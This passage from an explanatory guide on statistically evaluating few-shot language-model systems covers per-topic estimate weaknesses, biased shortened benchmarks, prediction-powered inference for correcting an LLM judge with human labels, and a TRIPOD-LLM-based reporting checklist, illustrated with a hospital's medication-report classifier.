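The method can do the most harm when a topic really is unusual. If the system does get half of the blood-thinner reports wrong, the estimate of 71% hides a serious weakness. The 95% intervals have a similar limitation, because their guarantee applies to the average over all topics, not to each topic. Fogliato and colleagues warn against using the method when only some of the topics matter. A hospital worried about blood thinners should label more of those reports.

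Perfect scores are a problem here, as they are for the normal interval. If the system gets all five reports on a topic right, σ² is zero and the method leaves the score at 100%. Calculating the variance from the overall accuracy would avoid this.

Shortened benchmarks can have the same weakness with unusual models. To save computation, developers sometimes keep only the questions that best predicted earlier models' scores on the full benchmark. If models that did well on common diseases also did well on rare ones, the short version could leave out rare diseases and still predict those models' scores accurately. It would then miss improvement on rare diseases in a model fine-tuned on them. A random selection avoids this bias, but 100 random questions give a margin of error of about eight percentage points at 80% accuracy. Neither kind of short test is a good substitute for labelled items from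 the team's own field.

### Correcting many machine-made labels with a few human ones

The 3,000 unlabelled reports can help too. The team could run its system on them and have another language model judge whether each answer is right. The judge will make mistakes, but the 140 labelled test reports show how its verdicts compare with the experts' labels. *Prediction-powered inference* uses this comparison to correct the judge's overall figure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method, which gives valid intervals without any assumption about how the judge works. In the weighted form that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes, the estimate amounts to

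estimate = h + λ × (J − j)

Here h is the system's accuracy on the labelled reports according to the experts, and j is its accuracy on the same reports according to the judge. J is its accuracy on the unlabelled reports, also according to the judge, and λ sets the weight given to the judge's scores.

Suppose h is 80%, j is 90% and J is 88%. The judge scores the system too high, but by the same amount on both sets, so the bias cancels out in J − j. Its score is two points lower on the unlabelled reports, which suggests that the labelled ones were slightly easier. With λ = 1 the estimate is 78%, and with λ = 0.5 it is 79%. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

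The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

where n is the number of human labels and N is the total number of items. These are the results for 140 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled reports:

| ρ² | Effective labels | Margin at 80% accuracy |
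|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 6.6 points |
| 0.2 | 173 | 6.0 points |
| 0.4 | 227 | 5.2 points |
| 0.6 | 328 | 4.3 points |

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If the system is right 80% of the time, a judge that always answers "right" agrees with the experts 80% of the time but adds no information. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of people's preferences between chatbot answers, but the correlation was only 0.18. With that correlation, the team's 140 labels would be about as informative as 145 labels without a judge.

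A judge may do particularly badly in a specialised field. If the system's errors come from breaking unwritten annotation conventions, a judge without information about those conventions will probably mark the same wrong answers as correct. The estimate would still be unbiased, but hardly more precise than the one from the human labels alone.

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that the usual version of the method (PPI++) can do worse than ignoring the judge when the sample is very small, because it estimates the best λ from the same few labels. Mani and colleagues calculated when this happens. For data that follow a bell curve and a very large unlabelled set, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2) for PPI++ to help. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.09 with 140, so the hospital team could expect at least a small gain from most judges.

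The intervals can also be too narrow. Mani and colleagues tested the method on protein structure data, where the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. With 20 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Estimating λ on each half of the labels and applying it to the other half improved coverage but required a higher correlation to be worthwhile. Arawjo's software instead pulls λ towards a more stable value. It does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each system.

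The method has given encouraging results with more labels. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used it to rank models on three sets of difficult questions, with 5% of the items labelled. The intervals contained the true value about 89% to 95% of the time.

All of this depends on choosing the labelled reports at random from the same collection as the unlabelled ones. If the team had labelled the easiest reports first, the judge's errors on them would be a poor guide to its errors on the rest. The team must also not adjust the judge's instructions after seeing its mistakes on the 140 reports, so tuning the judge requires additional labelled reports, which reduces the benefit.

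The correction matters even more when a judge compares two prompts, because the judge may be biased towards one of them. Arawjo simulated a judge that scored long answers too highly and a new prompt that made answers shorter but better. On 60 items, the judge's scores showed practically no difference between the prompts. After correction with 15 human-labelled items per prompt, the new prompt was ahead by 1.43 points on a 25-point scale (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true gain of 1.5. A judge can have this problem even if it agrees well with people. In other simulations, tests on the uncorrected verdicts of a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, often called "almost perfect" agreement, still gave false positives about 37% of the time.

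### What to report

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for health research with 19 main items and 50 subitems. It covers much of what a reader needs to judge a few-shot result, including the data researchers used to develop their prompts. It doesn't explicitly cover how many prompts they tried or how the score varied with different examples.

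Researchers often fail to report basic details of their prompts and data. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies, none of which reported its prompts in full. Only one cited the TRIPOD-LLM reporting checklist. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied that checklist to studies of kidney medicine and found that many omitted details of their prompts and described their data incompletely.

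A few-shot study in any field could use the following list. The examples assume that the hospital team kept 100 reports for testing.

| What to report | Example | What TRIPOD-LLM asks for |
|---|---|---|
| All labels used, and for what | 50 reports for examples and development, 100 for testing | Data used to develop prompts; sample size of each split |
| Number of settings tried | Six drafts, each with 5 and 10 examples | How researchers designed and selected prompts, but not how many they tried |
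| Draws of examples | 20 random sets of ten, with the spread of scores | Settings such as the random seed, but not draws of examples |
| Counts per class | 20 positive and 80 negative test reports | Number of items with and without the outcome |
| Paired results with intervals | Reports that only one system got right, and a 95% interval for the difference | A discussion of statistical uncertainty, but not paired results |
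| Baselines | The same instructions without examples; a model fine-tuned on the same 50 labels | Comparison with other models, people or standards |
| Model version and date | Exact version and the dates of the tests | Version and last training date; date of use for closed models |
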